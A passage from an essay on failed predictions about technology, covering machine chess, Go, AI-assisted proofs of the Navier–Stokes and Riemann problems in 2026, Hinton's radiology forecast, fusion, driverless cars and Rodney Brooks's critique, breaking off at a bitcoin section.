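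The argument failed because a chess program does not need a complete definition of danger. It can judge positions crudely, for instance by counting pieces, as long as it looks far enough ahead. If a piece is in danger, the program will find the line of play in which the opponent captures it. Looking further ahead takes computing power, and Papert complained that Dreyfus never asked what a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat world champion Garry Kasparov in May 1997, examined about 200 million positions a second, so it could examine 729 million in less than four seconds.

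In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter asked whether there would be chess programs that could beat anyone, and answered "No". He wrongly expected that any program strong enough would have general intelligence, and might say that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. He put this in a list of "Questions and Speculations" and warned that his opinions might change, but people who quote his answer usually leave that out.

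In *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis calls Hofstadter's prediction about chess "thoroughly disproved". Writing after Deep Blue's first match against Kasparov, in 1996, he pointed out that the machine could do little apart from choosing excellent moves, and could not answer the question "What is checkmate?" Davis also thought that Hofstadter was right in a deeper sense, because Kasparov had won that match by stepping back from the game, working out where the machine was weak and exploiting it. Kasparov lost the rematch a year later despite this ability. Davis had allowed for that possibility, and maintained that a reasoner who can abstract would still have far greater powers than one who cannot, which may be true but is no longer a claim about who wins at chess.

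In February 1996, Hofstadter told a reporter, "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't", and compared Deep Blue to an aircraft, which flies without flapping its wings. In *Doug Hofstadter*, a 2023 interview with Amy Jo Kim, he said he had once expected machines to take hundreds of years to come anywhere near the human mind, although he had never thought it impossible in principle. Deep Blue, the Go programs and then systems that could translate and converse had overturned some of his "most core beliefs". Asked how soon machines would eclipse people, he said that part of him thought five years, part of him thought twenty, and part of him had no idea.

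### Go

After Deep Blue's victory, skeptics of machine intelligence could still point to Go. A typical position has around 250 legal moves, so looking six turns ahead means considering about 240 trillion sequences. Experts also found it very hard to write a rule for judging who is winning, since the number of stones is a poor guide. David Fotland, who had written one of the strongest Go programs, said in 1997 that brute-force searching was "completely and utterly worthless for Go" and that a program would have to play "smart like a person".

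In the summer of 1997, the astrophysicist Piet Hut, a keen Go player, told a New York Times reporter that it "may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go", or even longer. The reporter repeated the remark in a 2016 article, which Deccan Herald reprinted, because a computer had done so within about 19 years.

Others were more optimistic. In August 1997 the programmer Hal Finney (1997) told an email list that players of the Foresight Exchange, an online betting game, put the chance of a computer Go champion before 2020 at about 60%. If Hut meant that a computer had an even chance of winning by 2097, with the same chance every year, his forecast implied about a 14% chance by 2020. The Brier score, where lower is better, would be 0.16 for the bettors and 0.74 for Hut. This is a single event, and Hut didn't state a probability, but the comparison shows that a much better forecast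 was available within weeks of his.

By 2014 Go programs could beat professionals when given a four-stone head start. *The Mystery of Go* (2014), a Wired article, quotes Rémi Coulom, who wrote one such program, on when a machine would win without the head start: "I think maybe ten years." He added that he did not like to make predictions, and the article said his estimate might be too optimistic. Almost all programmers believed computers would win eventually, but many Go players doubted it.

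Coulom's prediction failed within about a year and a half. In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program by Google's DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui by five games to none. Silver and Hassabis (2016) announced the result in *AlphaGo* in January 2016, and Oremus (2016), in *A Computer Has Beaten a Human Champion at Go. What Next?*, compared it with the Wired article from less than two years before. CNRS News' *Human vs Machine* reported that specialists had not expected a program to reach this level for another ten years or so. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. Lee said the match showed his own weaknesses "but not the weakness of humanity".

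Feng-Hsiung Hsu, the chief engineer of Deep Blue, made the best estimate of the date. He also said about ten years, but he said it in 2007, so he was off by roughly a year. He was wrong about the method, though. He favoured the kind of search that had worked in chess, and he doubted that Monte Carlo search, in which a program plays out many games from a position and counts the wins, would matter much in beating the best players. AlphaGo combined Monte Carlo search with neural networks. One suggested moves worth considering, and another estimated who was winning. DeepMind trained them on human games and on games the program played against itself. In May 2014 a reader of a physicist's blog had asked whether anyone had tried deep neural networks and reinforcement learning on Go, then added that this would not match the best existing programs.

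Fotland's condition was about right. AlphaGo relied on recognising patterns, and it looked at far fewer positions than a brute-force search would. Dreyfus's argument holds up better for Go than it did for chess, though not well. He had quoted the mathematician Claude Shannon's hope for a computer that worked "in terms of patterns, concepts, and vague similarities", which is a fair description of what a neural network does. But Dreyfus believed that this required a new kind of machine, and DeepMind did it with a new kind of program on digital computers. In 2007, when Hsu expected computers to master Go within ten years, Dreyfus considered the argument over and said "I figure I won", because the other side had given up.

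### The mood of 2015

Altman made his list a few months before AlphaGo beat Fan Hui. The people who found superhuman machine intelligence "prima facie ridiculous" had watched programs win at chess and the quiz show *Jeopardy!* without showing much ability at anything else. In one of the companion essays, Altman wrote that many people were "almost proud" of believing that nobody would ever reproduce their neurons' algorithms in silicon. But he conceded that researchers had made little progress in forty years on the parts that seemed really hard, such as learning and creativity.

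Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, made the best-known comparison of the period. In March 2015 he said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. Ng allowed that dangerous robots might appear in the far future. His claim was about priorities, so it could be reasonable even if superhuman machines were certain to come one day, provided they were a very long way off. He gave neither a date nor a probability for their arrival.

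Altman did suggest a way of estimating the date. He assumed that the brain has 100 trillion synapses, each firing five times a second on average, and asked when a computer could simulate that many events, which comes to 500 trillion a second. The fastest supercomputer of 2015 performed about 34,000 trillion operations a second, so by this very crude measure the hardware already existed, and the uncertainty was almost all about algorithms. Altman wrote that "we could be completely off track, or we could be one algorithm away". His "probably still decades away" was therefore a loose guess that allowed for machine intelligence arriving early. Ng's comparison to a crowd on Mars leaves much less room for that, since nobody expects Mars to become crowded early.

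### Mathematics

Mathematicians seemed to have the strongest reasons to dismiss machine intelligence. A chess program chooses from a short list of legal moves, but a mathematician may need an idea that nobody has had. When the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of the seven Millennium problems in 2000, the French mathematician Alain Connes said that people sometimes had "the wrong idea of maths" and thought computers would overtake it. The problems, he said, "are totally inaccessible to computers", a remark that Mint quoted in 2026.

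Dreyfus's defence, that he was describing the present, would not work for Connes. Connes used the present tense, but he was answering people who thought computers *would* overtake mathematics. He set no date and did not hedge, and "totally" suggests he would not have accepted even a distant date. He was right for 26 years, until OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. The problem is whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, and it was only the second Millennium problem anyone had solved. According to Mint, OpenAI's AI found the solution in 88 hours.

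A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, sets a tight limit on how far the number of primes below any given number can stray from a smooth estimate. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's AI, Claude. As the newsletter Understanding AI describes, he released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step, and independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that every step was valid.

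In May 2026, Daily Maverick's column *Crossed Wires* still described the problem as "the sort of fortress that AI was never expected to invade". It turned to the American-based mathematician Terence Tao as the person best able to judge. Tao had said in 2024 that using a chatbot was like advising "a mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student". He was describing the chatbots of the time and did not rule out later progress. By December 2025 he expected AI to sweep through thousands of conjectures within a few years, and he told Live Science, in *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems*, that some of them might be "quite high-profile ones".

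Terence Tao expected the Riemann hypothesis to take longer. In March 2026 he said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that mathematicians prized such problems partly because they were "pretty sure" that a proof needed a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant fields. In October he named a date, but reports differ on how strongly he put it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him as saying, 35 days before the announcement, that the problem needed "something beyond current AI… maybe 2050". Understanding AI reports that he speculated that a proof with AI's help might come in 2050. The New Indian Express gives a stronger version, in which nobody could expect a solution *before* 2050 and finding one would take people and machines working together, a new kind of AI and new mathematics.

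Removing the "maybe" turns Tao's rough central guess for an event he thought likely into a claim that it would not happen in the next 24 years. Velpeau's and Rutherford's predictions lost their qualifications in much the same way, but Tao's lost its "maybe" within weeks. Tao was also taking AI very seriously that autumn. In *Why one of the world's greatest mathematicians is on a 'war footing'*, Bumiller found him doing very little mathematics because he was busy with AI's effects on the field.

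Tao was partly right about how the proof would come about. Alpöge chose the approach, which combined two ideas from a simpler setting, and Claude "far outpaced" him towards the end. Alpöge used a version of Claude that Anthropic had not released. His timeline of the work begins with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October, about ten days before Tao's remark, so one of the first steps was probably already public when Tao spoke.

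Other forecasters did no better. On Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, the expected date was about 2035 just before the announcement and in the 2040s as recently as July. Mowshowitz warns that many users do not update their forecasts, so their real expectation was probably somewhat earlier, though not close to 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters, people with a proven record in forecasting tournaments, whether anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year. They put the probability at 10%, which gave them a Brier score of 0.81.

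Claude's forecast was even worse. When someone asked it for the chance that an effort of this kind would succeed within 40 days, it answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". At that rate, it would take about 150 years to reach even odds of success. Claude later said its biggest mistake was not considering why anyone would ask. A very specific question about an unlikely event is some evidence that the event has happened.

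One forecaster had money at stake. In December 2024 the mathematician Daniel Litt bet Matt Schwartz, at even odds, that nobody would prove the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2026. Schwartz won $200 with 41 days to spare. Litt had also joked in March 2025 about a person who expected AI to prove the hypothesis in 2026 but did not expect Apple to improve its voice assistant until 2027. The joke has aged badly, but the bet says very little about his confidence. If he thought the chance of a proof was p, his expected profit in dollars was

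200(1 − 2p)

This is positive for any p below 50%. Litt would have taken the bet whether he put p at 40% or 0.01%, and so would almost every other mathematician. Someone who was certain should have offered Schwartz much longer odds, and would have lost much more by doing so.

At least one person named the correct date in advance. In July 2026, a social media user who posts as Myk wrote a story in which the Riemann hypothesis is settled on 21 November 2026, the day the checkers certified the proof. In the same story, Gödel's theorem collapses the following February, which cannot happen because the theorem has been proved. If enough people write such stories, one will contain the right date, and readers will hear about that one afterwards.

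### Dismissals and late estimates

Each of these forecasts was too pessimistic, but they were not all wrong in the same way. The table compares the wait each one implied with the actual wait.

| Forecast | Wording | Implied wait | Actual wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreyfus on chess, 1965 | "the boundary is near" | No end on digital computers | 32 years to beat the champion |
| Hofstadter on chess, 1979 | "No", as a speculation | No end for a pure chess program | 18 years |
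| Connes on Millennium problems, 2000 | "totally inaccessible" | No end | 26 years |
| Hut on Go, 1997 | "may be a hundred years" | 100 years | 19 years |
| Hsu on Go, 2007 | About ten years | 10 years | 9 years |
| Coulom on Go, 2014 | "maybe ten years" | 10 years | About 18 months |
| Tao on Riemann, October 2026 | "maybe 2050" | 24 years | 5 weeks |
| Metaculus on Riemann, November 2026 | About 2035 | 9 years | Days |

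Dreyfus and Connes confidently dismissed machine intelligence and were wrong. Hofstadter gave a similar answer, but with less confidence. The other five expected the machine to win eventually and were wrong only about when. A reader who relied on Connes would have had no reason to prepare for what happened in 2026, while one who relied on Coulom would have prepared too slowly.

The last two rows look the most embarrassing, partly because any forecast of a long wait looks absurd if the event comes soon after. If Metaculus users gave a proof a 50% chance of coming by 2035, spread evenly over the time until then, they gave a little under 1% to the 40 days in which it came. Tao's guess, read the same way, implies about 0.3%. People who held these probabilities should have been very surprised, but they hadn't ruled out a proof that soon. The eight rows also don't show that AI experts usually underestimate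 the speed of progress, since most of these remarks are famous for having failed. Hsu's estimate, which was about right, is much less well known.

### The shifting definition

Altman's complaint that people change the definition of intelligence whenever a program gets good at something predates most of those programs. In 1968 Papert argued that Dreyfus had two choices. He could say that the chess program Mac Hack was not a significant development because it was no world champion and did not think like a person. That would mean he had only denied that machines would be superhuman, so researchers who hoped for ordinary competence were not deluded. Or he could admit that he had been wrong about chess. But he had used the same method to draw all the other limits he had set for machines, and Papert asked how anyone could tell which of them to trust.

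Hofstadter had good grounds for his remark that chess did not require thought, although it looks like a clear case of what Altman had in mind. Hofstadter had believed that only a generally intelligent machine could beat everyone at chess. Then a machine came close to doing so, and it plainly wasn't generally intelligent, since it could not say what checkmate was. This was evidence against his belief about chess, so he had to give it up. It is reasonable for people to stop using a test when they learn that it is easier than they thought.

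The same dismissal is harder to defend in 2026. The system that helped prove the Riemann hypothesis is a version of a general-purpose chatbot. It can explain checkmate, and it can talk about poetry with someone who is bored with chess, as Hofstadter's imaginary program would have done. A sceptic who says the proof needed no real intelligence therefore cannot argue, as Davis could about Deep Blue, that the machine does nothing else.

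Some mathematicians question whether the machine did mathematics. Eugenia Cheng, quoted in The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, compares the proof to a helicopter that flies to the top of Everest, a great achievement in helicopters that has "nothing to do with mountaineering". Hofstadter made a similar comparison with wings thirty years earlier. After the proof, Tao complained that "we've learned almost nothing mathematically" from it and likened the work to strip-mining. He could hardly have invented this standard to belittle the result, because he had argued six weeks earlier, in a lecture at Caltech on 9 October, that solving problems was only a means to broader ends, as The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* reported. Both objections are about what mathematics is for, so they do not make Connes's prediction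 correct. He said that computers could not reach the summit and made no exception for how they got there.

Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, has a different objection. When Elon Musk declared after the proof that superintelligence had arrived, LeCun replied on 22 November that this was "a rather strange kind of superintelligence". He wrote that "we still don't have level-5 autonomous driving", meaning a car that can drive itself anywhere a person could. A 17-year-old learns to drive in about 20 hours, he said, while companies have billions of hours of training data. He added that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without prior training (NDTV, 2026).

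Two readers responded to the driving example but didn't address the robots. One said that the 17-year-old has had 17 years of training. This is a fair point about the 20 hours, since a teenager can already see, judge distances and guess what pedestrians will do before the first lesson. The other pointed to the driverless cars that already carry paying passengers, but these run only in places and conditions their operators have chosen, which is why LeCun specified level 5.

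LeCun had already used the example of a teenager who learns to drive in 20 hours in a 2022 paper on how to build more capable machines. He did not pick this test after losing an earlier one, so the complaint about moving definitions does not apply to it. Altman is more open to criticism, because his own examples in 2015 included self-driving cars, and eleven years later LeCun could still cite full self-driving as unsolved. Musk also moved a definition when he counted help with one extraordinary piece of intellectual work as superintelligence.

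A sceptic's new test should be judged on its merits if it was public before the machine passed the previous one. If the sceptic also says that the new task requires something machines lack, the earlier failed predictions count against that explanation. People made such claims about chess, Go and the hardest mathematics, for reasons that sounded good at the time, and all three were wrong. This is a small and badly biased sample, but it is enough to make "a machine would need real understanding for that" a weak argument without further evidence.

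### Where the 2015 dismissal stands

"Prima facie" means at first sight, so the people on Altman's list were claiming that the idea of superhuman machine intelligence was too silly to need a rebuttal. That claim has failed. Eleven years later, a machine has done much of the work on a problem that mathematicians had been unable to solve since 1859, and serious researchers disagree about whether superintelligence is already here, is a year or so away, or needs methods nobody has found yet. Anyone who still doubts it has to give reasons, as LeCun does.

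A more modest claim, that no such machine exists yet, remains in dispute, partly because people disagree about what counts. Altman's term covers intellectual work, which may not include driving a car or clearing a table. If it doesn't, LeCun's examples show that machines lack something important, but not that they fall short of this particular standard. Understanding AI raises a doubt that fits the term better. It suggests that a model might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding or produce a podcast. Mathematics and programming are unusual in that a computer can check the answer. This gives an AI a clear signal to learn from, which wedding planning lacks.

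The newsletter points out that both this and the opposite are possible, since writing a proof takes skills similar to those used to improve AI models. Evidence from a wide range of ordinary intellectual work could settle the matter, but people would first have to agree on which tasks to include and how well a machine must do them. According to NDTV, researchers have no universally agreed threshold for superintelligence.

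## Promises that failed and dismissals that held up

Enthusiasts have been wrong about machine intelligence for as long as sceptics have. Simon's forecast about chess, which provoked Dreyfus, was one of four that he and Allen Newell published in 1958. They expected that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics admired, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. The chess forecast took almost forty years to come true. The others are hard to date because they never said, for example, who would decide whether a theorem was important.

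In 1965 Simon went further, predicting in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. He was wrong by more than forty years. But Simon, who was also an economist, did not expect mass unemployment, because he thought people would move to the jobs where machines had the smallest advantage over them. Later forecasters often forgot this distinction between what machines can do and who will still have a job.

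The most extravagant promise of the period may be a misquotation. In November 1970 Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would exist in "three to eight years". Minsky insisted that the reporter had misquoted him, as Pamela McCorduck records in her history of the field, *Machines Who Think*. His own 1967 book is a safer source. In it he predicted that the problem of artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. That was also too optimistic, though he allowed much more time.

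Promises about driverless cars usually had dates, and the people who made them were often trying to sell the cars.

| Who and when | Promise | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin of Google, 2012 | Ordinary people would ride in driverless cars within five years | Google's sister company Waymo opened driverless rides to the public near Phoenix in 2020 |
| Ford, 2016 | Driverless cars for ride-hailing, in large numbers, by 2021 | Argo AI, the company developing Ford's system, shut down in 2022 |
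| Elon Musk of Tesla, 2016 | A Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Tesla missed the date |
| Elon Musk, 2019 | More than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Tesla began a small service in Austin in 2025, with a safety monitor in each car |

In late 2026, driverless taxis serve a number of American and Chinese cities, but nobody can buy the drive-anywhere car LeCun had in mind. Because Brin promised just a first experience of the technology, he was only about three years off, whereas the promises that failed badly were about scale.

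### Hinton and the radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton did much of the early work on deep learning, the method behind modern AI, so few people were better placed to say what it could do. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, he compared radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans, to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff and not yet looked down. He said that people should stop training radiologists now because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better within five years, then added, "It might be ten years". *Is the Singularity Near*, an article on a website about MRI, gives the fullest wording of his remarks. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that the other two AI researchers on stage, Rich Sutton and Yoshua Bengio, did not object.

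Gans separates Hinton's prediction, that software would read images better than radiologists, from his advice to stop training radiologists. The advice follows only if hospitals would then need far fewer of them, and Hinton did not defend that claim.

The claim about capability looked good at first. *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, by the researcher Deena Mousa, describes a program called CheXNet that by 2017 could detect pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. But most such programs answer one question about one type of scan, and their accuracy can drop by as much as 20 percentage points at a hospital whose scans they were not trained on. One radiologist told Mousa about a program that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding. When Hinton's five years ran out in 2021, no software could read the full range of scans that a radiologist reads.

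His ten years ended in 2026, and by then the gap between radiologists and AI models was much smaller. Researchers at Ashoka University in India test AI models on RadLE ("Radiology's Last Exam"), a set of difficult cases. On the first version, in September 2025, radiologists got 83% right and the best model about 30%. Two months later, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reported 51% for a new Google model, ahead of the trainees' 45%. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* explains that the second version, released in 2026, deducts points for confident mistakes, much as the Brier score does, and gives zero for "I don't know". Radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 and the best model 758. Counting only correct answers, the best model was nearly level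 with them.

Those are hard cases. Mosaic Clinical Technologies' *Vision-Language Model-Powered Radiology Shows Gains in Detection and Efficiency* describes the company's own continuing study of more ordinary work, covering more than 237,000 CT and X-ray exams. The company's reviewers, who did not know whether a finding came from a radiologist or a model, found that serious errors were about as common in the AI's draft reports as in the radiologists' originals, or less common. Hinton's main forecast was clearly wrong, but "it might be ten years", which people tend to leave out, was not far off.

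The employment claim failed completely. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, cites an estimate that the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years. The American College of Radiology puts the rise at 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. Radiology Business' *Radiologist pipeline barely keeping pace with population growth* reports 38,306 radiologists in 2022. Average pay reached $571,000 in 2025. In May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 posts, about a fifth of them open for more than 60 days.

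The advice would have done real harm if medical schools had followed it. Radiologists train for about five years after medical school, so people already in training would have kept the numbers up until about 2021. According to the ACR, about 2.5% of radiologists were leaving the profession each year by 2022. With nobody to replace them, five more years at that rate would have shrunk the profession by

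1 − 0.975⁵ ≈ 12%

in the middle of a shortage.

Hinton first retreated in May 2025. He told the New York Times that he had been speaking only about image analysis, and AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports that he thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. In a June 2026 interview with the Big Technology podcast, *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), he called the forecast "way early" and explained why. He said that demand for health care is elastic, so when AI helps radiologists read scans faster and more cheaply, hospitals order more scans. He also said that he had misjudged the job, because his idea of a radiologist came from a former student who did not particularly like people and only read scans. Hinton added that he hadn't thought of the forecast as a public statement, just a lecture at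 a hospital. He may have been mixing up two occasions, because when he made the forecast on the conference stage, he mentioned having said it at a hospital.

Both reasons are sensible, but they do not explain why the profession grew. Mosaic found that its models made radiologists about 27% more efficient on CT scans, so hospitals would need to order 27% more scans to keep the same radiologists fully occupied. If reading makes up 30% of the cost of a scan, the time saved would lower that cost by only about 6%, which is probably too little to increase demand by 27%. Speed may matter more than price. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the 2000s, reports came back in about half the time, and Mousa notes that the use of imaging per insured patient rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008. Hinton's mechanism is therefore real, but AI had not sped up the work much by the time the shortage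 appeared. Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists* (May 2026) still found that AI was not delivering productivity gains fast enough to ease costs or workloads. An ageing population and wider insurance coverage probably account for more of the extra scans.

Mousa cites a study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. If software had taken over all of that work, each scan would need 64% as much of a radiologist's time as before. Caseloads grew by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, so the total workload would be 0.64 × 1.25, or 80% of what it was, and the profession would have shrunk but not disappeared.

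Radiologists are still busy mainly because software has not taken over the reading of scans. Medicare and Medicaid, the American public insurers, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final read. Many malpractice policies do not cover diagnoses that software makes alone. Some hospital managers think these rules are now the only obstacle to replacing radiologists. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York's public hospitals, said that "we could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment". AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* rejects this claim, arguing that the technology is not ready. If Katz is right, the employment forecast could still come true, though many years late.

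Hinton still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, but when the interviewer asked whether there would be more or fewer radiologists, he said he didn't know for sure. He was less cautious about call centres, where he thinks demand is not elastic and AI will replace everyone, though this time he gave no date.

### Vacuum cleaners, cheap electricity and fusion

Nuclear power inspired promises as bad as the dismissals. In 1955 the New York Times quoted Alex Lewyt, the head of a vacuum cleaner company, as saying that nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners would probably be a reality within ten years. Spacecraft generators use the heat of plutonium-238, which gives off about 0.57 watts per gram, and turn about 6% of it into electricity. At that efficiency, a 500-watt vacuum cleaner would need roughly 15 kilograms of plutonium and would give off more than 8 kilowatts of heat, even when switched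 off. Vacuum cleaners in the Pittsburgh area did run partly on nuclear power after a station at Shippingport began supplying electricity there in December 1957, but that probably wasn't what Lewyt meant.

Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, made the best-known promise in September 1954, when he told a dinner of science writers that "our children" would enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter". His son and his biographer later said that he was thinking of fusion, which the government was then researching in secret. Thomas Wellock, the historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, has argued that he meant nuclear power more generally. In a television interview a few days after the speech, Strauss compared the electricity to water, which many American homes then got for a flat fee. So he was predicting a flat fee, not free power, and he put it a generation away.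 It was still a poor forecast, because customers have to pay for the power station and the wires even if the fuel costs nothing.

People have predicted dates for controlled fusion since at least 1955, when the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha said that people would find a way to control it within two decades. In January 1958 Cockcroft, whose proton experiments Rutherford had been discussing in 1933, said he was 90% certain that neutrons from a British machine called ZETA came from fusion. He was wrong, and his team withdrew the claim within months. His Brier score was 0.81, the same as Fermi's for a chain reaction, but Cockcroft erred by being too optimistic.

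An American government plan of 1976 was more careful, giving several dates for a demonstration fusion power station depending on the budget. With the most generous funding the station might run by about 1990, and with funding at roughly the existing level it would never be built. Congress did not provide the generous budget, so the early date was not really a failed forecast. No fusion plant sells electricity yet. In December 2022 an American laboratory got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light, but the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid.

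### Three dismissals that were right

In March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced in Utah that they had produced fusion at room temperature by passing a current through heavy water with a palladium electrode. Five weeks later, at a meeting of physicists in Baltimore, Nathan Lewis of Caltech reported that his team could not reproduce the result, and his colleague Steven Koonin blamed the two chemists' "incompetence and perhaps delusion."

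Physicists had a strong argument against cold fusion. Fusing two nuclei of heavy hydrogen releases about 3.7 MeV on average, and about half of the reactions also release a neutron. One watt of heat requires about 1.7 trillion reactions a second, which would produce more than 800 billion neutrons. Fleischmann and Pons reported about 40,000, too few by a factor of roughly 20 million. If the heat had come from ordinary fusion, the radiation would have killed anyone who stayed near the apparatus. Fleischmann and Pons suggested that an unknown nuclear process was responsible, but other laboratories, including a Google-funded group that published its results in 2019, could not find one.

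Rutherford's accounting was just as sound, but he extended his conclusion to methods he hadn't examined. The critics of cold fusion were judging an apparatus that supposedly already worked, so they didn't have to guess what someone might invent later. They would have been wrong to claim that fusion can never happen at low temperatures, because physicists had observed it in 1956. In that process, short-lived particles called muons pull two nuclei close enough to fuse, though nobody has got useful energy from it.

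The EmDrive is a sealed metal cone filled with microwaves. Its inventor, the British engineer Roger Shawyer, said that it produced thrust without expelling anything. A NASA team reported in 2016 that a version of it gave 1.2 millinewtons per kilowatt. Even a perfect torch, pushed along by its own light, gets only

1/c ≈ 0.0033 millinewtons per kilowatt

where c is the speed of light, so the claim was about 360 times too large for a device that emitted nothing. Many physicists dismissed it at once, because momentum is conserved and a sealed box cannot push itself along. In 2021 a group in Dresden showed that the apparent thrust came from parts of the apparatus warming up and bending. Newcomb had also relied on a law, but his law limited only larger copies of the same flying machine. Conservation of momentum applies to every sealed box, whatever is inside it.

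The third case is a commercial product, a road surface made of solar panels by the construction company Colas. A kilometre of it opened in Normandy in December 2016, at a cost of about €5 million. Marc Jedliczka of CLER, a French network that promotes renewable energy, told Le Monde that it was a gadget and that people could be more certain it was expensive than that it worked. In 2017, its first full year, the road generated about 150,000 kilowatt-hours, roughly half of what its backers had announced. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, that is worth €15,000 a year, so the road would take more than 300 years to pay for itself.

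Solar panels in a road lie flat under dirt and lorries, while the same panels on a nearby roof can face the sun. Better solar cells would not have overcome this objection, as technical progress overcame Newcomb's, because they would have improved the roof panels just as much. Anyone who dismisses a product can ask whether the advance that would make it viable would also help its rivals.

These cases, like Altman's, were easy to choose in hindsight. But the critics' argument in each case, unlike Newcomb's or Rutherford's, covered everything they needed to rule out.

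### Brooks's seven mistakes

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who ran MIT's computer science and AI laboratory and co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, tried to explain why promises about AI fail. He wrote *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* (Brooks, 2017) in response to warnings about superintelligence and a news story that robots would take half of all jobs in 10 to 20 years. He thought that human-level AI was possible but much further away than most pundits believed, and that they made the same seven mistakes about it.

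Brooks began with Amara's law, the idea that people overestimate a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. He expected both to happen with AI, but the law gives no way to tell when the short run ends. He also warned against treating future AI as magic. If nobody knows how a technology will work, nobody knows its limits, so its believers can answer every objection by saying that it will be powerful enough. This is still a good reason to distrust some arguments about superintelligence, but people who don't know a technology's limits also cannot be confident that those limits are low.

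Two of the mistakes concern what people infer from a demonstration. Someone who recognises a photograph of people playing Frisbee can also say roughly how far a Frisbee flies and whether a three-month-old baby can play. In 2017 a program that labelled the photograph correctly had "no chance" of answering such questions. Brooks said that people who expect it to answer them are confusing performance with competence. He thought that words like "learn" and "understand" encouraged this confusion because they mean much more when applied to people. CheXNet is an example, because it could not read other scans, as a doctor who outperformed a panel of specialists on pneumonia certainly could.

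The general warning still applies to the models that make confident mistakes on RadLE, but the Frisbee example is out of date, since ordinary chatbots now answer all of Brooks's questions. Brooks also wrote that each new problem needed its own training data and a specially designed learning program, but a single model can now discuss a photograph, write software and help prove a theorem. He said that no program in 2017 could understand one page of code as well as a student after a month of classes. Like Dreyfus's remark about amateur chess, this described the programs of the time. Nine years later, Claude helped produce a 17-million-line proof in a programming language.

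Brooks's argument about exponential growth has a mixed record. Between 2003 and 2007, the storage on a $400 iPod doubled every year, from 10 to 160 gigabytes. If the doubling had continued, an iPod in 2017 would have held about 160,000 gigabytes, but the best iPhone that year had 256, because customers already had room for all their music. This is a good warning against extending a curve without asking what drives it. Brooks then called the success of deep learning "an isolated event" and argued that no law predicted when another would come. Within three years, researchers at OpenAI had found that the errors of language models fall smoothly and predictably as developers add computing power and data. This didn't guarantee any particular ability, but it meant that progress was much more regular than he had supposed.

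The sixth mistake, which Brooks named after Hollywood, is to imagine a world that stays the same except for one astonishing machine. He expected lesser machines to come first, so that people would have time to adapt and would not be surprised. Those machines did come first, and more than a billion people now use them, but forecasters who had watched every step were still surprised and misjudged the date of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis by years.

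Brooks was most accurate about the speed of deployment. Hardware is expensive and lasts a long time, and he had seen factories still running software from 1990. He predicted that driverless cars would take "decades, not years", counting from 1987, when a German team's van drove itself for 20 kilometres on a motorway. He wrote that real deployment might come four to six decades after that, between 2027 and 2047. Waymo's first public service started a little before this range, and cars that can drive themselves anywhere do not yet exist. He has since published predictions with dates, which are easier to score. Radiology also supports his view that deployment is slow, because the software improved much faster than hospitals, insurers and regulators changed.

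But Brooks applied the point to "almost all innovations in Robotics and AI", and chatbots spread faster than almost any earlier technology. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and reported 800 million weekly users less than three years later. This was possible because it costs almost nothing to send new code to people who already have the hardware, as Brooks's own essay explains. He did not foresee how much AI could do through a phone or a laptop, without a robot or a car.

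## Bitcoin price forecasts

Forecasts for bitcoin, a digital currency that no bank or government issues, are much easier to check than promises about driverless cars, because anyone can look up the price afterwards. The bitcoin entry on Altman's list dates from November 2013, when the price first passed $1,000. Within weeks, a finance professor made an equally bold forecast in the opposite direction.

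### Ten thousand dollars or ten

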